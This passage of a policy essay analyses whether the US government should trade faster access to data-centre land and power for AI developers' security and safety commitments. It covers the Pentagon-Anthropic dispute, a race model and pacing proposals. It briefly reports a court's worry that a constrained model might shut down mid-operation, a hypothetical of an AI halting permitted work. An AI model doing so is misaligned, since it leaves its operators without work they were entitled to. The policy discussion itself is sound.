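An agency can become lenient without anyone lobbying it. For instance, an Energy Department official who delays a site over an unfinished security audit puts the department's own end-of-2027 target at risk. Investment is also much easier to announce than prevention. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration projected $1.5 trillion of investment when the President signed BAAJA, but no one can produce a similar figure for the thefts that good security prevented.

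President Biden's lease terms would have given the agencies another reason to be lenient, because the terms also secured the government's access to the developers' models. The Defense Department could therefore have been a developer's landlord, inspector and customer at once.

As a customer, the department would have good reason to insist on security commitments, because anyone who stole the weights could study the model the department relied on. It would have mixed incentives on safety commitments. If a new model failed a test for biological weapons knowledge just as commanders wanted to start using it, officials would be under pressure to accept a weak fix.

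The United States has had this conflict of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. The Minerals Management Service leased out the seabed for oil drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from it and regulated the rigs' safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the Interior Department divided those jobs among separate offices. The explosion had several causes, and separate offices might not have prevented it, but an agency that depends on an industry's revenue is a poor choice to regulate that industry's safety.

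Biden's order only partly separated leasing from security oversight, since NIST would choose the security standards but the departments leasing out the land would enforce them. A good standard does little if the department enforcing it doesn't want to find a breach, so an outside body should carry out the inspections as well as choose the standards.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

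In 2026 the government pressured Anthropic to remove safety limits the company had set. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of use barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered.

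That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. IFP would use the same law to get turbines to data centres sooner.

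Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed within days. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. The department still kept negotiating. On 4 March an under secretary wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here", and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos.

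Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, along with the ban on federal use and the order to contractors. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond first.

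On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. As of October, the San Francisco case was before another appeals court, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

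The government was buying software here, not granting access to infrastructure. One can also reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. But a buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from customers whose work had nothing to do with the military.

If Anthropic had also been waiting for a federal lease or a priority order for transformers, officials would have had more to threaten it with. Six months passed between the ban and Lin's judgment. Leaving a finished 1-gigawatt site idle for that long would cost about $2 billion, even if the developer won its case. So supporters who hope future officials will use access to demand safety commitments have to accept that other officials could use it to make developers drop those commitments.

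Some supporters of the trade seem to see the danger. IFP joined a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The trade association CCIA, which also filed a brief, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk.

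### Permits as political weapons

Officials of both parties have used permits and leases against industries they disliked, and the Institute for Progress has compiled a long list of examples. The Obama administration closed a million acres to uranium mining leases in 2012. Under President Biden, approvals of gas export terminals went from taking two or three months to taking ten to sixteen, and then stopped for a time. In July 2025 the Interior Department began requiring the secretary's office to sign off on every renewable energy permit, even for an access road.

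These were policy choices, and voters may have wanted some of them, but companies still have trouble planning projects that take longer to build than a president's term. According to the journal American Affairs, investors have to price in the risk of a hostile future administration even when the current one is friendly. Senators of both parties agreed in January 2026 that an administration shouldn't cancel fully approved projects just because its priorities differ, according to *A Permit Should Mean Something*, from Rep. Scott Peters' office. BAAJA's sponsors used this argument to limit agencies' discretion.

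The Institute for Progress also counts it as abuse when an agency stalls an application to push the applicant into terms the agency prefers. The trade is uncomfortably close to this, and the main difference is what happens to a company that refuses. If a normal review takes 24 months and developers that accept security commitments get one in 12, those that refuse still get the normal review. The offer becomes a threat if officials let normal reviews drift to 36 months so that more developers sign. BAAJA's deadlines therefore make the trade fairer, even though they leave the government with less to offer.

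Officials have already used other government benefits to bargain for unrelated concessions, including shares in Intel, a cut of chip sales to China, and lower drug prices in return for faster reviews. An AI developer seeking to open a site could expect similar requests.

### Rules against favouritism and what they cost

Congress could reduce these risks by writing a few rules into any law that created the trade.

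| Rule | What it would help prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria before anyone applies | Terms written to suit one company | Months of drafting, and less room to adjust for an unusual site |
| Admit every company that meets the criteria | Officials choosing favourites | The government may not have enough land or equipment for everyone |
| Have a separate body set the standards and inspect the sites | Leniency by an agency that wants sites to open | Another approval, which may arrive late |
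| Publish the signed contracts and any waivers | Secret concessions | Time to remove sensitive details, and less privacy for developers |
| Let companies challenge decisions in court | Retaliation and unexplained refusals | Long uncertainty, and lawsuits from rivals that want to cause delay |

Publishing the criteria is probably the best value, because the government does most of the work once and every later applicant can use the result. Large companies could still influence the text, though. In a 2006 study of almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules, Yackee and Yackee found that agencies changed the rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. The government could pay independent security experts to review the drafts, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

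Open entry works for faster paperwork, since an agency can hire more reviewers, but not for turbines or 16 federal sites. For those, the government would need some way to choose among qualified companies. An auction would favour the richest, while a lottery would be fair but might give the best site to the company least able to build on it.

A separate body is only as independent as the law makes it. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the same President as the secretaries awarding the land. Congress could protect the body's head from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has become more hostile to such protections.

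Court review needs a remedy that makes officials act without making them careless. The FREEDOM Act, a House bill that preceded BAAJA, would have charged agencies between $1,000 and $100,000 for each day they missed a permit deadline. Legal Planet's *The FREEDOM Act and Permit Certainty* (2026) supports the bill's limits on delay and revocation, but warns that large compensation could have serious unintended consequences. The top charge is less than 1% of the $11 million a day that an idle 1-gigawatt site costs its owner, so it wouldn't cover a developer's losses. But the money would come from the agency's own budget, which could hurt a small agency, and an official might approve a poor security plan to avoid paying.

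The table leaves out a rule that seems important in light of the Anthropic dispute. Congress could list the commitments an agency may ask for and forbid the agency to withhold access for any other reason, including a developer's public statements or its limits on how customers use its models. Officials would then have to wait for Congress to amend the list if they discovered a danger it didn't cover. Congress could avoid some of that delay by listing broad subjects, such as theft of model weights or help with biological weapons, and letting the standards body update the tests.

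Such a list would control favouritism better for security commitments than for safety commitments. A developer that officials dislike can often prove that it met a security commitment, but officials who judge whether a model is too dangerous have more room to favour developers they like.

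## Whether the trade would ease or worsen the race between developers

Supporters want the trade partly because a developer that takes precautions alone can fall behind its rivals. But in exchange for the precautions, the government would give developers faster access to infrastructure, which could bring the most capable models sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare for them.

### A simple model of the race

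In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

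Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a one-in-n chance of winning anyway, and the cut makes that win riskier, at an expected cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

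s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, they choose complete safety. With μ = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals, it is 80%. Two rivals who cared half as much about beating each other would both choose complete safety.

Knowing more about each other makes the teams less careful. When everyone's capability is public, the best team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team, divided by e. The two bitter rivals are often close in capability, so the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Security commitments may therefore have a benefit that Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss, because if theft cut the leader's advantage from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader would cut its safety by the same amount.

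The trade can enter the model as a government bonus of 0.3 to the score of any team that accepts a safety level of at least 0.7. A bitter rival that starts at a safety level of 0.5 loses 0.2 from its score by accepting, but gains 0.3 from the bonus. If its one competitor also accepts, the bonuses cancel out and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 30%. Neither team would then do better by dropping out of the trade.

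The model simplifies real races. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams might differ in their enmity and be unsure about one another's capabilities and the final outcome. Real developers also release one AI system after another, and a company in second place can still cause a disaster. Perhaps most importantly for the trade, the model doesn't include time. Giving both teams a bonus in the model changes only their safety, whereas giving two real developers faster access to power would let both finish sooner.

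### Six months saved and two months spent

Suppose two equal developers would each have their next frontier model ready in month 30. Faster access would save six months, and the precautions would add two.

| Policy | Both models ready in | Extra precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | Month 30 | No |
| Free access for everyone | Month 24 | No |
| The trade, if both accept | Month 26 | Yes |
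| A legal duty without special access | Month 32 | Yes |
| A legal duty with free access | Month 26 | Yes |

If only one developer accepts the trade, it finishes in month 26 and its rival in month 30. Each developer is therefore better off accepting whatever its rival does, because it either gains a four-month lead or avoids falling four months behind. If both accept, neither gains on the other, but the most capable models arrive four months sooner than with no special access and two months later than if everyone had free access.

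Whether the trade speeds up AI depends on what the government would otherwise do. If the Energy Department would otherwise lease its land to developers without AI conditions, as current policy allows, adding the conditions slows the developers by two months. If it would otherwise lease them no land, the trade brings their models forward by four months.

A trade that only one company accepts could also make its rival more reckless. A developer four months behind might try to catch up by skipping four months of testing. A legal duty with free access would produce the same dates as a trade that everyone accepted, and would also stop companies from refusing the precautions.

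### How much risk the precautions have to remove

Someone who expects the trade to bring models forward can still support it if the precautions are good enough. As an illustration, suppose a model that arrives in month 30 with ordinary precautions has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Each month of earlier arrival adds half a percentage point, because researchers and governments have less time to prepare. Arrival in month 26 then raises the risk to 12%. To bring it back to 10%, the promised precautions have to remove a fraction r of the risk:

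12% × (1 − r) = 10%, so r ≈ 17%

If the precautions remove 40% of the risk, it falls from 12% to 7.2%, and the trade is clearly worthwhile. If they remove only 5%, the risk falls only to 11.4%, and granting no special access would have been safer. Someone who thinks each month adds two percentage points of risk would want the precautions to remove 44% of it.

The trade can much more easily improve on free access. Without the precautions, models would arrive in month 24 with a risk of 13%. The precautions would delay them by two months, which alone would lower the risk to 12%.

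A safety commitment that stops the release of dangerous models could plausibly remove a sixth of the risk. A security commitment mainly removes the risk from theft. If stolen models account for a tenth of the risk, even perfect security can't directly remove a sixth of it. IFP's zones, which require only security, would therefore look worthwhile to someone who considers theft the main danger, and probably harmful to someone who mostly fears what the developers' own models will do.

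### Whether strict terms would send projects abroad

A developer that dislikes the terms can usually refuse them and build on private American land, so the trade gives it less reason to leave the country than a strict legal duty on American sites would. Relocation becomes likely only if a foreign site is nearly as good as the federal one. If a federal site would open in month 26, a Gulf site in month 28 and a private American site in month 30, the developer would probably take the federal site. If officials then asked for another three months of security work, the federal site would open in month 29, a month after the Gulf site.

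Chip controls make it harder for developers to avoid the trade's safety commitments by moving to the Gulf, because recent export licences for the region came with security requirements. The published terms don't require developers to test their models, though, so a developer that moved there might still avoid that commitment. The Commerce Department could prevent this by making the same testing a condition of the licences.

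Export controls do much less to stop developers from moving to a close ally. Exporting chips to countries such as Canada and Britain generally doesn't require a licence, so officials there could offer a developer land and power without Washington's conditions. A duty that applied to every model sold to American customers would be harder to escape, since few frontier developers could do without those customers.

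Relocation could also defeat the purpose of a security commitment. IFP argues that American agencies can protect a site better in the United States than abroad, so a very strict standard that pushed training to the Gulf might leave the model weights less secure than a moderate standard that kept training in Ohio. No frontier developer appears to have moved a site to avoid AI conditions, but hardly any American site has had them.

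The trade would not directly bind Chinese developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Compared with unconditional access, two months of precautions would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead. The trade would still add four months to the lead compared with no special access.

### Binding rivals without an agreement between them

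Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could escape a dangerous race by agreeing to take fewer risks. American companies that try this may face antitrust claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, and acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day.

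Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged strong pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

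The case gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise one another, even if public replies to an essay may not amount to an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said the work didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

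The trade offers a way around this problem. If an agency publishes a testing condition and each developer accepts it in its own lease, the developers take on the same restraint without promising one another anything. Each can take the precautions knowing that every rival that signed must do the same.

The companies could spoil this by privately agreeing which terms they would all accept. They may generally lobby together for government action, but official approval doesn't make a private agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval would not have protected oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but the Attorney General must first find that an agreement's purpose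 could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition.

At the end of September, President Trump and six rival AI companies signed a voluntary, legally nonbinding accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An agency could make some of the same promises enforceable by writing them into leases, though only for companies that wanted the land.

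In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing down. A limit on every developer's pace can protect whoever is already ahead. Having a government set the terms also partly answers this objection, because Anthropic would not be writing the rule, though it would have the same interest in a limit.

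### The pacing proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. The law would also control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

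OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate as models passed each threshold. A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism has some force because, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports, OpenAI left the first threshold open.

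These proposals are encouraging for supporters of the trade, because a company that already wants a restraint to apply to everyone should ask for less in return for accepting it. For instance, a lease could include Amodei's waiting period, with evaluators checking which model the developer's researchers use. The waiting period would be a safety commitment because it would give people time to find problems in a model before it helped build the next one.

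Anthropic also took some steps alone. It promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly short. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

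### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it isn't a neutral judge of modest measures. But the low figure is plausible, because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its other research.

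The same group's modelling gives much larger effects for waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that modelling to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, 42 days once | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | About 0.06 days |
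| 14-day wait after each new frontier model | 37 days, to superintelligence | 2.6 days |
| 60-day wait after each new frontier model | 126 days, to superintelligence | 2.1 days |

The last column compares each total delay with the length of a single wait. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur, and because each one keeps the best new model out of the research that produces the next. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

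The two-to-three-day estimate shows that delaying one step need not delay dangerous capabilities by the same amount. The six-month example above assumes that a month saved at a building site brings a model forward by a month. If only 6% carried over, as with Anthropic's delay, opening the site four months sooner would bring dangerous capabilities forward by about a week, and the two months spent on precautions would delay them by only three or four days.

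But the estimate doesn't show that construction delays are equally harmless. Anthropic kept its chips during the six weeks and could use them for other research, whereas a company whose data centre opens late has fewer chips for both training and research. A shortage of power or transformers can also hold back every developer at once for years.

The effect of one site depends on how much of a developer's computing power it supplies. For a company with ten equal sites, opening the eleventh four months late would probably make little difference to its next model. A 5-gigawatt campus that doubled a developer's computing power could matter far more, and IFP wants the government to speed up these very large sites.

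A government could try to offer faster construction without speeding up AI research as much. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds. A lease could reserve, say, half of a new site's chips for serving customers and let auditors check the records. The developer could still move research to its older sites and serve customers from the new one, so the limit would have to cover all its data centres.
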